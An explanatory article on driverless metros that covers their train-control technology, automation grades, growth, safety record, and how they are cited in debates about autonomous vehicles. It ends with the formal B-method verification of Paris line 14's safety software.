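# Driverless metros as a precedent for claims about autonomous AI systems

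## What is a driverless metro, and what is its record?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains carry passengers without a driver. In its full form, called unattended train operation, there are no staff aboard at all. Computers on the train and beside the track start each train, keep it to a safe speed, stop it at the platform and work its doors, while a small team in a control centre supervises the line. The first unattended lines opened in Japan and France in the early 1980s, and sixty cities had at least one by the end of 2023. Like other metros, they have their own track, with no road traffic or level crossings, and with fences and platform doors to keep people off it. People cite them in disputes about self-driving cars and other autonomous AI systems because they have carried the public for more than forty years with nobody at the controls.

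### From one station to the next

While a train stands at a platform with its doors open, a scheduling computer in the control centre compares the timetable with the clock and requests a route to the next station from the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes. If the route includes points, the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another, the interlocking moves them, checks that they have moved fully into position, locks them there and blocks any route that would cross the train's path. Long before computers, Victorian signal boxes did the same job with sliding metal bars.

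The train then needs a limit on how far it may go. On most driverless lines, communications-based train control (CBTC) sets this limit. CBTC covered 72% of the unattended kilometres in service at the end of 2018, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) by UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, whose members include operators, authorities and manufacturers. Under CBTC, the train measures how far it has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels, corrects the measurement whenever it passes a transponder at a known spot on the track, and reports its position by radio. A trackside computer uses these reports to send each train a point that it may not pass, set a safe margin behind the tail of the train in front. The point moves forward as the train in front does. Older systems divide the line into fixed blocks and admit one train to each, which keeps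 trains further apart.

Train protection (ATP), which runs on a computer aboard the train, turns the limit into a speed. It holds a map of the line's gradients and speed restrictions, and it calculates again and again whether the train could still stop in time. In simplified form, the distance needed is

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and b the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. To take some illustrative values, a train at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) with a two-second delay and a guaranteed deceleration of 1 metre per second squared needs about 44 + 247 = 291 metres. Real systems add allowances for slopes, for errors in the measured position and for the chance that the motors are still pulling when the brake command arrives. If the distance to the limit shrinks to the distance needed, train protection cuts the motors and triggers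 the emergency brake.

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. It accelerates, coasts and brakes within the limits set by train protection, and is designed to stop the train with its doors at the right places on the platform. Further transponders on the approach let it correct its braking several times.

The doors can open only after the equipment has confirmed that the train has stopped in the right place and checked which side the platform is on. If the station has platform screen doors, they open at the same time. When the waiting time is over, both sets close. The motors get no power until a circuit through all the doors confirms that they are closed and locked.

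People supervise driverless trains throughout their operation. Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles* describes how employees in Nuremberg's central control centre monitor operations and can intervene in an emergency. Such staff do not drive the trains in normal service, but they can hold a train at a station, speak to its passengers over an intercom and send colleagues to it.

None of these steps requires the train to detect obstacles. Train protection uses the positions that other trains report, so it does not detect a fallen branch. Some trains have a bar ahead of the front wheels that triggers the brake when it strikes something, and some stations have sensors that detect a person on the track. But operators rely mainly on walls, fences and platform doors to keep the line clear.

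### Protecting the train and driving it

Train protection and automatic train operation do different jobs, and engineers build them to different standards. If automatic operation fails, the train may overshoot the platform, jolt its passengers or run late, but if it drives the train too fast, train protection applies the brakes. If train protection or the interlocking fails, two trains can collide. For these functions, rail standards require SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, which allows a dangerous failure about once in 100 million to a billion hours, or roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years for a single device running continuously.

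A metro can remove its drivers in stages because driving and train protection are separate functions. On many lines with drivers, a protection system already stops the train at a red signal if the driver does not. When automatic operation takes over the driving, the protection system can keep the same principles, but it has more to check because there is no driver to notice a coat caught in a door.

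A metro train also has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm, which other machines often lack. For a train, that state is nearly always standing still. An electric current has to hold the emergency brake off, so a cut cable or a failed computer stops the train. The limit that the following train has received keeps it from running into the stopped one. Standing still can be dangerous, above all in a tunnel that is filling with smoke. But braking is almost always possible and almost always the right response, so designers have far fewer situations to foresee.

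None of these classic systems contains machine learning. Engineers wrote the interlocking's rules and the braking calculation in advance and supplied the map of the line. The software does not learn from experience or recognise objects. In 1987 the Japanese city of Sendai opened a metro line on which fuzzy logic from Hitachi did the driving and gave a notably smooth ride. Fuzzy logic works with graded conditions, such as "slightly too fast", where ordinary program logic has only yes or no, but people write its rules too. In Sendai it belonged to the driving layer, on trains that still had drivers. Operators are now adopting AI, though mostly for peripheral tasks. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study from the international arm of the Paris metro operator, recommends it for maintenance and as an aid to supervision.

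### GoA4 is not Level 4

The rail industry grades lines by who does the driver's tasks, on a scale called Grade of Automation (GoA). The first four columns of the table below follow UITP's version of the scale. The last column gives the nearest level on the scale for cars, though the match is rough.

| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Acts in a disruption | Nearest SAE level |
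|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Driver | 0 |
| GoA2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | 2 |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant | 3 or 4 |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 4 |

In London, the Victoria line runs at GoA2 and the Docklands Light Railway at GoA3. At GoA4 the train needs no staff aboard, though an operator may still choose to put some there. The word "automatic" in the bottom row does not cover every failure. UITP concedes in *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) that in rare large failures, when the systems are down, the line depends on trained staff.

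The scale for cars comes from the engineering society SAE International. At Level 0 a human drives, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the human watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human within its operational design domain, the places and conditions its makers built it for. If something fails, it must reach a safe stop without help. A Level 5 car is not limited to a domain.

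By these definitions an unattended metro would count as Level 4, with its own line as the design domain, but that does not make it an achievement equivalent to a Level 4 car. Both scales classify systems by who does a task, not by how hard the surroundings make it. Rails steer a metro train, so its computers control only its speed, and they receive the positions of other vehicles by radio. At GoA2 the driver looks out for people on the track. At GoA4 the builder of the line has to protect them in another way, and UITP names platform screen doors that keep people out or detectors that stop the trains when someone gets in. A builder can therefore meet a good part of the demands of GoA4 with physical barriers. At the end of 2018, 77% of stations on unattended lines had platform screen doors.

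A robotaxi, which carries passengers on public roads with no driver aboard, has no such help. Its computers have to find the lane, recognise a cyclist and predict whether she is about to turn. Even among road vehicles, the same SAE level can cover very different tasks, since a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi in city traffic at night can both be Level 4. The scales also differ in scope, as GoA4 includes operating the doors and handling emergencies, whereas the SAE levels cover only the driving.

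### How the lines spread

Automatic driving came before driverless trains. When the Victoria line opened in 1968, its trains ran by themselves between stations, but a driver in the cab worked the doors and watched the track. The Port Island Line in Kobe, a light rubber-tyred railway that opened in February 1981, usually counts as the first driverless metro. Lille opened a small automatic metro called VAL on 25 April 1983, and Vancouver opened its SkyTrain, which had no platform doors, in 1985. All three were medium-sized systems by big-city standards. Paris line 14, which opened in 1998, brought unattended trains to a busy line in the middle of a large network. Engineers had mathematically proved parts of its safety software correct.

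All of these lines were driverless from the start. Converting an existing line is harder because the old service has to keep running during the work. Nuremberg completed a conversion in 2009. Paris followed in 2012 with line 1, the city's oldest, which had run automatically with a driver in the cab since 1972. Conversions have remained a minor source of driverless lines, and in 2018 UITP expected them to supply under 7% of driverless metro growth over the next decade.

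UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) shows that unattended metro grew from about 205 km in 2000 to 2,279 km at the end of 2023, or 11% of all metro track in the world. China has opened many more driverless lines since then. The Chinese urban rail association's annual report for 2025 (中国城市轨道交通协会, *城市轨道交通2025年度统计和分析报告* (2026)) lists 1,984 km of fully automatic lines at the end of that year, up from 167 km five years earlier. Its separate survey of lines (中国城市轨道交通协会, *2025年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026)) shows that 54% of the urban rail length that opened in mainland China in 2025 was fully automatic. Chinese statistics use that term for GoA3 and GoA4 together, but GoA3 makes up little of the total. The association's latest count (中国城市轨道交通协会, *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026)) shows 1,925 km running at GoA4 on 30 June 2026.

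These figures make the usual world total out of date. RATP Dev, citing a market analysis from February 2024, puts the world's GoA4 network at more than 2,300 km. Its map for 2025 gives China 1,000 km, a little over half of what the Chinese association counted at the end of that year. A better estimate starts from the 2023 total, of which China had about a third, leaving some 1,500 km elsewhere. Adding the Chinese figure for mid-2026 gives about 3,400 km, excluding newer lines outside China such as the six in Riyadh, which total 176 km according to Gulf News' *List* (2025).

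However, the sum mixes two definitions, and the choice of definition affects the total. UITP leaves out suburban railways, for instance, while the Chinese association includes them. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km for 2023, nearly 600 km less than UITP's other figure for that year. The total is probably well above 3,000 km, but these figures don't support a more exact number.

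### The safety record

In 2019 UITP credited full automation with "an impressive safety record, with no fatalities in over 35 years". This must refer only to deaths caused by the running of the trains, since the same document discusses minimising suicides, not ending them. Intelligent Transport's *Championing the case for automated metros* reports only one serious operational incident, leaving aside those on platforms and tracks. It places this incident in Osaka at the end of the 1980s, with a few dozen injured. The accident actually happened on 5 October 1993, when a train failed to brake at the terminus and hit the buffers, injuring 217 people. Later accidents include a train that set off in the wrong direction in Yokohama in 2019 and a collision in Kuala Lumpur in 2021 that injured 213 people. In the Kuala Lumpur case, a train's computers had failed, and a driver called in to take it to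 the depot drove it the wrong way. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died when a train left with them caught between its door and the platform door, after a staff member had misused the door controls. In Taichung, Taiwan, in 2023, a passenger died when a train hit a crane that had fallen on the track. This is still a short list for more than four decades of service, but UITP's 2019 claim of no fatalities no longer holds.

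France keeps systematic counts. The state's technical service for guided transport, STRMTG (2020), recorded 1,276 safety events for 2019 on metros and part of the Paris express network, with driven and driverless lines combined. None was a derailment or a collision between trains, and 93% were falls or knocks from doors. For 2020, STRMTG (2021) listed one collision. Because trains so rarely collide on either kind of line, the absence of collisions on driverless lines is weak evidence that removing the driver made them safer.

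The driverless lines are also mostly newer than the others, and in France nearly all of them have platform doors, which have a large effect of their own. In 2019 STRMTG counted 5,431 intrusions onto tracks without such doors and 24 onto tracks with them. These counts aren't adjusted for traffic, but traffic can hardly explain a gap of that size. A before-and-after study of Paris line 1 would also have difficulty separating the effect of the doors from that of automation, because the operator installed platform doors as part of the conversion. Driven lines with automatic train operation share the driverless lines' protection against speeding and missed signals, as UITP itself acknowledges. The latest STRMTG report, *Rapport annuel 2024 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d'exploitation* (Fasquel, 2025), takes a more careful approach, estimating the influence of platform doors and of automation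 separately, per million trips. But even this report includes overrun signals and speeding only for lines with drivers, and obstacles detected on the track only for lines without them.

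## What do people use driverless metros to argue?

People draw opposite lessons from the record of driverless metros. Some infer that machines can run without human supervision, others that they can do so only on a track of their own. Since robotaxis appeared, some have also used driverless cars to argue about trains, while trade unionists ask who will lead the passengers out when a train breaks down. The claim that metros show how slowly automation spreads is separate, since it concerns their history and not whether to trust them. Most of these arguments come from interviews, blog posts and mailing lists, where people rarely state every premise and often leave out the doubtful one.

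### Machines can be trusted with nobody aboard

During the strikes on Southern Rail and the London Underground in 2016 and 2017, an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked whether transport networks needed staff at all. Its main example was the Docklands Light Railway, driverless since 1987, with 99% of services leaving on time.

The article's argument extends well beyond that railway. It argues that machines have no minds of their own, so they are more predictable than people, and engineers can test them in controlled surroundings before releasing them. They may be unable to improvise, but ordinary situations are far more common than strange ones, so a vehicle that always handles the ordinary ones correctly is the better choice. Engineers can build the experience of many human drivers into every vehicle, and computers don't get drunk, get angry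 or go on strike. Running a train between stations is simple enough for existing technology, so in the article's view the biggest obstacle is the public's reluctance, which will fade with experience. People still connect driverless trains with strikes. When another walkout stopped most of the Tube in September 2025, the newspaper City AM ran a debate on whether it was time for driverless trains.

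The Docklands railway is a weak example, because punctuality doesn't measure safety and every train has an attendant aboard. Honolulu's Skyline, an elevated line that opened in 2023, suits the argument better. Its project director, Vance Tsuda, told the Associated Press that there had been no crashes or injuries associated with automation (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). Tsuda also considers full automation safer than a mix of computers and staff, because a person is far more likely to miss an open door and clear the train to leave.

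With its missing steps supplied, the argument is:

1. Driverless metros have run for years with nobody aboard, and automation has caused very little harm on them.
2. They are safe because computers respond in the same way every time and never lose concentration.
3. The computers that drive other vehicles are like this too.
4. Therefore other vehicles can also run safely with nobody aboard.

Tsuda speaks only about trains and would need only the first two premises. The accident record partly supports his view of human error, since staff made mistakes in Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai, but the trains in Osaka and Yokohama malfunctioned without any staff error.

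The argument needs the third premise to extend from trains to cars, but The Conversation article gives little support for it. A classic metro is predictable because engineers wrote its rules in advance. A self-driving car recognises objects using a machine-learning model trained on examples, and nobody can list beforehand how it will classify every scene. The article moves from the Docklands trains to a self-driving bus in Las Vegas without mentioning this difference. It also cites the figure that human drivers cause 94% of American road accidents, which cannot show how often a computer would have failed in the same places.

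Its point about ordinary situations also needs qualifying, because the amount of harm matters as well as the frequency. Suppose that over ten million journeys human staff make routine mistakes that injure ten people, and that computers make none. If a single emergency in those journeys injures twenty people whom staff would have brought out unharmed, more people are injured with computers in charge. A metro train avoids most such cases because it can nearly always stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't rely on being able to.

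### The record belongs to the track

The technology site The Verge quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that developers should work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around self-driving cars, instead of building AI to cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked this proposal in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* (2018), and refused to believe that anyone had seriously made it. He replied that the whole promise of self-driving cars had been that they would fit into existing streets. He also argued that if everyone could change their behaviour on request, road deaths could end at once without new technology.

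In a postscript, he wrote that driverless train systems have elaborate safeguards to make sure people can never get onto the tracks, such as the glass walls and doors on airport platforms, and that their routes pass above or below all other traffic. He expected cities to confine self-driving cars to certain areas rather than accept poor safety from them.

His readers offered counterexamples. One pointed out that the Docklands railway has open platforms, and Brooks answered, correctly, that a member of staff on each train controls the doors. Another mentioned Vancouver, where the trains and many platforms have no staff. Brooks replied, wrongly, that glass walls separate Vancouver's passengers from the tracks, but SkyTrain has no platform doors. He added, more accurately, that the system relies on attendants, its own police and an average of 23 cameras in each station. His claim that people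 can "never" reach the track is therefore too strong, though Vancouver does have other safeguards.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, makes the point more cautiously, leaving room for other causes of the metros' safety. He told The Christian Science Monitor that tracks, and dedicated tracks especially, are "an important simplifier that automated road vehicles don't enjoy" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *India's driverless Metro*).

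On a mailing list for safety engineers, Bruce Hunter wrote that work on autonomous vehicles lacks the rigour of work on driverless trains, even though the vehicles also lack the advantage of tracks. Olwen Morgan (2019) replied, in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, that tracks give autonomous trains all their safety advantages over autonomous cars. Morgan argued that tracks solve the problem almost entirely by physical engineering, and that nobody should expect software to do better without them.

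In the next message, however, Morgan praises devices other than tracks, such as the notched bars of London's old interlocking machines and a tube of mercury at the mouth of some small tunnels. A train too large for the tunnel breaks the tube, the mercury runs out, and the broken circuit cuts the power to the train. These are physical safeguards too, but engineers had to design them, and a railway could have tracks without them. Morgan also concedes that the bars cannot stop a train from running into another ahead of it on the same track. On a modern metro, software prevents such collisions.

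All three could accept the following argument:

1. On a driverless metro, barriers and a separate route keep other traffic and nearly all people out of the train's way.
2. The metro's safety depends on this separation.
3. Cars on public streets do not have it.
4. Therefore the metro's record is poor evidence that driverless cars are safe.

Morgan's version also requires that the separation and the rails account for the whole advantage. If Hunter is right that part of it comes from how engineers specify and check the trains' software, car makers could copy that part without building tracks.

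### If cars can do it, trains should

While others usually argue from driverless metros to newer autonomous systems, Baruch Feigenbaum argues from robotaxis to trains. He directs transport policy at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that has advocated automated transit. He starts from the premise that American robotaxis have recently overtaken American trains in automation. He told the Associated Press that a vehicle on the road, with "all of these various obstacles coming at it", should be much harder to automate than one on fixed rails. He blames transit operators for the lag, saying that "basically the transit world is where innovation goes to die."

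1. Driving among obstacles on a road is harder to automate than driving on rails.
2. Robotaxis already carry passengers with no driver.
3. A train does not need a driver for anything that a taxi can do without.
4. Therefore trains can run without drivers, and where they do not, the fault lies with the operators and not with the technology.

This argument is sounder in form than arguing from metros to cars, because success at a hard task is decent evidence that an easier one is possible. The argument from metros to cars starts with the easier task, so it proves little about the harder one. Feigenbaum shares his first premise with Morgan, who would use it to reject the metro as a precedent for cars.

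The argument proves something few people doubt, since driverless metros already exist. A robotaxi is harder to build than a driverless train, but it can be easier to introduce because it carries its own cameras and computers and uses existing streets. Converting an old metro line means rebuilding much of it, and Washington's plan for a single line would cost nearly $1 billion, so operators' reluctance to convert need not be mere timidity. The third premise is also disputable, because driving is only part of a train driver's job.

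### Nobody aboard to help

John Samuelsen, a former New York subway worker who leads the Transport Workers Union, calls automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He argues that passengers on a stranded train would have to evacuate themselves, "which is a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail". The third rail lies beside the running rails and carries the train's current, at a voltage that can kill anyone who touches it.

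1. Now and then a train stops between stations and its passengers have to leave it.
2. The track is dangerous, above all where there is a live third rail.
3. If there are no staff aboard, the passengers will have to find their own way out.
4. Therefore it is unsafe to run trains with no staff aboard.

Samuelsen's argument does not depend on how well the computers drive. A line with a perfect record of avoiding collisions could still handle an evacuation badly, so Tsuda's evidence from Honolulu does not rebut it. An attendant who never touches the controls, such as GoA3 lines have, would meet the objection, so the argument does not justify keeping drivers in particular.

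The premise that passengers would be on their own is doubtful, because the control centre can switch off the current and send staff to them. Randy Clarke, who heads Washington's transit authority, says it would still need people to respond to emergencies even if it didn't need them to run the trains. The dispute is then about how long those people take to arrive and whether frightened passengers will wait. They probably will in a stalled but well-lit train. If there is smoke in the tunnel, a few minutes may be too long, though a single driver at the front of a packed train could not do everything either. Samuelsen gives no cases or figures that would help settle this. He represents workers whose jobs are at stake, and Tsuda also has an interest, since he runs the line he speaks for.

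### Less patience with public railways

Trust also depends on how people react when something goes wrong. Washington's trains had some automatic features when the metro opened fifty years ago. In 2009 a collision near Fort Totten station killed nine people, and federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling system that keeps trains apart. The metro then turned off automatic train operation, which Clarke says is a separate system that had nothing to do with the crash, and restored it only in 2024 and 2025. According to Clarke, the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years.

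David King, who researches automated transport at Arizona State University, thinks this is typical. In his view, a public railway needs a perfect success rate to keep the public's trust, while people tolerate some failure from private firms. He points to the rockets SpaceX has blown up and argues that a similar run of explosions would cripple NASA's budget.

If King is right, a robotaxi service and a metro can both win public acceptance with very different levels of safety, and acceptance is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But his evidence is thin. SpaceX's explosions mostly involved test flights and cargo with nobody aboard, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to injured passengers. When a robotaxi from the private company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors,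 later gave up the robotaxi business. Public railways don't always need a perfect record either, since Osaka and Kuala Lumpur still run driverless trains on the lines that had the crashes.

### Does trust in trains carry over to cars?

London is a good place to check whether experience builds trust, as The Conversation predicts. Passengers have used the Docklands trains for almost forty years, and trains on several Tube lines run automatically between stations. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reported that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with staff aboard.

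Londoners are much less supportive of robotaxis. In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,053 adult Londoners for the London Assembly's transport committee, 29% supported the use of robotaxis in London, 42% opposed it, and the rest took neither side or did not know (GLA, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026).

These results are not directly comparable, because the November question was about riding, whereas the June question asked whether people supported or opposed robotaxis "in principle". A Londoner could feel safe in a robotaxi and still oppose robotaxis to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and 25% named job losses among their main concerns. However, the June poll also asked about riding, and only 29% said they would be likely to ride in one. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, a companion to the November article, is a closer match. It reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable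 about self-driving cars, even though they tend to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers. So the wording does not seem to explain the gap between trains and cars.

Lack of experience may explain part of it. The London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) points out that nobody ran robotaxis commercially in Britain when the committee published the June poll. Londonist's *Robotaxis* attributes some of the opposition to a fear of the unknown that will dwindle. Yet when Londoners could choose up to three concerns, only 28% picked the newness of the technology. More picked the risk of collisions (41%) or a technical failure (39%), and the most common choice, at 48%, was the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. This last concern is close to Samuelsen's worry about trains. It is also a sensible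 reason to trust a driverless metro more than a driverless car, since a closed track prevents many unexpected situations.

Robotaxis have carried passengers in several American cities for years, but 71% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (*Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable*). Most of them have probably never had the chance to try one, so national polls like this one do not settle how much experience matters.

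A survey can test whether trust in driverless trains carries over to driverless cars only if it asks the same people about both. The law firm Kennedys did this in six countries and territories, probably in 2019. Kennedys' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* expresses surprise that only 31% of British respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains, given the long history of the Victoria line and the Docklands railway. The table shows the percentages of respondents who were somewhat or very comfortable with each vehicle, taken from LondonLovesBusiness' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*, and the gap calculated from them.

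| Place | Driverless trains | Driverless buses | Driverless taxis | Gap between trains and taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58 | 32 | 29 | 29 |
| Hong Kong | 32 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Australia | 36 | 25 | 25 | 11 |
| UK | 31 | 22 | 23 | 8 |
| China | 59 | 56 | 55 | 4 |
| US | 28 | 24 | 25 | 3 |

Singapore, the most telling case, suggests that familiarity with driverless trains does little to make people comfortable with driverless cars. It has had unattended metro trains since 2003, and people there were twice as likely to be comfortable with driverless trains as with driverless taxis. Its figure for taxis was only four points above that of the United States, where few people ever ride a driverless metro. China does stand out, but the most popular driverless vehicle there was a car of one's own, at 66%, which looks more like general enthusiasm for the technology than an effect of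 riding the metro.

In every place, the figures for buses are within three points of those for taxis, although buses, like metros, are public transport. Respondents apparently distinguished between road and rail, much as Brooks and Smith do, and cared little whether they would share the vehicle with other passengers. A more recent poll fits this pattern. In November 2025 the campaign group Clean Cities questioned 8,418 adults in nine European capitals and summarized the result in the title *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis*.

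Still, the Kennedys figures are totals for each place, so they cannot show whether the same people trusted both trains and taxis. In Britain, the 23% who were comfortable with taxis might all be among the 31% who were comfortable with trains, or the two groups might barely overlap. Even a large overlap would not prove that one attitude led to the other, because people who like new technology may trust both from the start.

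Academic researchers have mostly studied other questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, discusses cars and driverless trains under the same heading. Its example for trains is a 2017 survey by Fraszczyk and Mulley about the driverless metro then planned for Sydney. Many respondents worried about safety and reliability, and attitudes varied with the kind of transport respondents preferred. The line had not yet opened, so the survey could not measure how riding it affected people's attitudes.

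A much larger study, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), used answers from 18,603 people in 17 countries to model what makes people intend to use Level 3 cars. It tested five influences: how useful, easy to use and enjoyable people expect the car to be, whether people around them approve, and whether they have the means and support to use it. Usefulness, enjoyment and the approval of others mattered most. The study did not test experience of driverless trains, though that experience might affect one of the five influences. For example, passengers who find automated trains useful might come to expect the same of cars.

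A better test would be to ask the same people about self-driving cars before and after a driverless metro opened in their city, and to ask people in a similar city without one at the same times. If opinions of the cars improved only where the metro had opened, that would be good evidence that trust in driverless metros carries over to cars. Nobody appears to have published such a study, although new lines open often enough to allow one.

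## What was proved about the software, and what was not?

The best evidence that the software in driverless trains deserves passengers' trust comes from Paris line 14. Before the line opened in 1998, engineers proved that its safety-critical programs met a written specification. This method, called formal verification, covers every sequence of events that the proof's assumptions allow, whereas a test tries only one. If any of those assumptions is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

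RATP, which runs the Paris metro, turned to proof after trouble with SACEM, a speed control system for the express line RER A. SACEM's software dates from 1988, and nobody could be certain it had been tested enough. Pelhate (2001), who ran RATP's safety software workshop, recounts in *B : Une méthode de développement de logiciels sûrs* that engineers then rewrote the specification formally and tried to prove the software correct. They found about twenty errors in the design and the code, and the system entered service a year late. For line 14, RATP chose the B method, in which engineers prove the software as they write it.

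### From specification to code

A B development begins with an abstract machine, which sets out in the language of sets and logic what a piece of software has to do. It contains variables, which hold the data, and operations, which change them. It also contains an invariant, a statement about the variables that must always be true. For each operation, a tool called Atelier B generates proof obligations, the statements that engineers must prove for the development to count as correct. The most important kind has the form

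I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I

where I is the invariant, P the condition under which the operation may run and S the change it makes. The expression [S] I stands for whatever must be true before the change for the invariant to be true after it. In words, if the invariant is true when the operation starts, it must still be true when the operation ends. A separate obligation covers the starting state. Once engineers have proved all of these, no series of operations can make the invariant false, however long it is.

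Computers cannot usually run an abstract machine, so engineers rewrite it in steps called refinements, each closer to ordinary code. In a small example from *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, a presentation on the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, the abstract version of the trackside software has a set of occupied blocks, the sections of track that may have a train in them. One safety property requires a block to be in the set if its detection equipment registers a train. The refined version replaces the set with a table that marks every block TRUE or FALSE. A further invariant links the two versions by requiring that the set contain exactly the blocks marked TRUE. New proof obligations then require that anything the software does to the table match something the abstract version allows it to do to the set.

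The last refinement uses B0, a reduced language that has no sets and no statements about "every block" or "some block" (Leuschel 2024, *Programming in B*). A code generator translates B0 into an ordinary programming language, which was Ada on line 14.

### A braking rule and its proof

A simplified train protection program shows how such a proof works. Take a train at 20 metres per second, with a delay of two seconds before the brakes take hold and a guaranteed deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. To stop, it needs

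2 × 20 + 20²/(2 × 1) = 240 metres.

Let x be the position of the front of the train, v its speed and L its limit, a point set a safe margin behind the train ahead. Let r be the part of the braking delay that is still to come. It is two seconds until the software commands the emergency brake, and then it counts down to zero. The invariant is

x + r·v + v²/2 ≤ L

The left-hand side is the point where the train will stop if the brake command comes now or has already come. The second and third terms are never negative, so the train has not passed its limit as long as the invariant holds.

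Suppose the software runs twice a second. In each cycle, it calculates where the train would be half a second later, and how fast it would be going, if the motors pulled as hard as they can, say at 1 metre per second squared. If the invariant would still hold then, the train may run on. Otherwise the software cuts the motors and commands the emergency brake, which stays on until the train stands still. The proof has to cover everything that can happen in a cycle:

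- **The train runs on.** The software allowed this only because the invariant would survive the strongest acceleration. With any weaker acceleration the train is slower and further back, so the invariant holds with room to spare.
- **The brake command has come, but the brakes have not taken hold.** The speed stays the same. In half a second, x grows by v/2, while r·v shrinks by v/2, so the sum does not change.
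- **The brakes are working.** At the guaranteed deceleration, every metre travelled takes a metre off the remaining braking distance, v²/2, so the sum again stays the same. If the brakes are better than guaranteed, it falls.
- **The train ahead moves.** It can only move forward, so L can only grow.

The invariant also holds at the start, when the train is standing behind its limit. It therefore holds in every later cycle.

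A programmer might well have chosen a simpler rule that brakes the train when the distance to the limit is shorter than the stopping distance. If the limit is 260 metres ahead and the train needs 240 metres to stop, this rule does not brake. After half a second of full acceleration, the train needs 251.1 metres and has only 249.9. Tests could easily miss this, because it happens only at certain combinations of speed and distance. But the proof obligation for the simpler rule is false, so no one can prove it, and the failed attempt helps the engineer find the mistake.

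Refinement exposes even smaller errors. Train protection software written in B calculates braking curves with whole numbers, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020). If the paper's example is in centimetres, a train at 2,050 centimetres per second has a braking distance of 21,012.5 centimetres, which whole-number division cuts to 21,012. The proof fails until the programmer rounds up, even though half a centimetre would hardly matter on a railway.

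The finished proof covers every speed, every distance and any number of cycles, provided that:

1. the brakes take hold within two seconds and slow the train by at least 1 metre per second squared, whatever the slope and the weather;
2. the motors never pull harder than the software assumes, and they stop pulling at the brake command;
3. the measured speed and position are correct, or the software allows for the largest possible error;
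4. the train ahead does not move backward;
5. nothing else is on the track;
6. the computer carries out the program as written.

Each of these assumptions matters. If slippery rails reduce the deceleration to 0.8 metres per second squared, the same train needs 290 metres to stop and can pass its limit by 50 metres. The fifth assumption failed in Taichung when a crane fell on the line.

### Line 14 and its successors

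Line 14's safety-critical software consisted of over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Lecomte and colleagues report that no bugs were found after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in service since October 1998. They work for ClearSy, the firm behind Atelier B, so they are hardly neutral. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, quote a similar statement, that "not a single malfunction has been noted in the software". But Falampin worked for Siemens, which has adapted line 14's system for other metros. RATP was the customer, but it had also promoted the method. A software error that caused an accident on a busy Paris line would have been hard to conceal for so long, but a minor error would not have been, so the claim that there were no bugs at all depends on reports from interested parties.

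Proving software on this scale takes both machines and people. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical later project for train protection, in which Atelier B generated 23,000 proof obligations and proved 83% of them automatically. Engineers had to guide the tool through the other 17%, or about 3,900. To make this easier, they added 3,000 mathematical rules. A false rule could let the tool "prove" a false statement, so the rules needed proofs too. The tool proved 85% of them, and people had to prove the remaining 450 or so by hand. In such cases the engineer writes the proof in ordinary language and a third party checks it.

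The table compares this project with three others. The figures for the last one come from *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017), which describes a real train controller without naming its line.

| Software | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | 115,000 | 27,800 | not given |
| Roissy shuttle, trackside | 184,000 | 43,600 | 97% |
| Typical train protection | 101,000 | 23,000 | 83% |
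| Large train controller | 500,000 | 160,000 | most |

The method largely replaces unit testing, in which programmers test each small piece of code separately. The development process Pelhate describes still includes tests of the assembled system. He says the method costs about the same as conventional development and produces better quality.

### Outside the proof

Engineers proved only the safety-critical part of the software. The typical train protection project also contains 110,000 lines of handwritten code for other functions, slightly more than it has in B, the method used for the proofs. Train protection is supposed to keep errors in that handwritten code from becoming dangerous. Even in the critical part, B covered only code that runs in sequence without interruption. According to Pelhate, it did not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software between the program and the hardware.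 Engineers therefore had to show by other means that a correct brake command would arrive in time.

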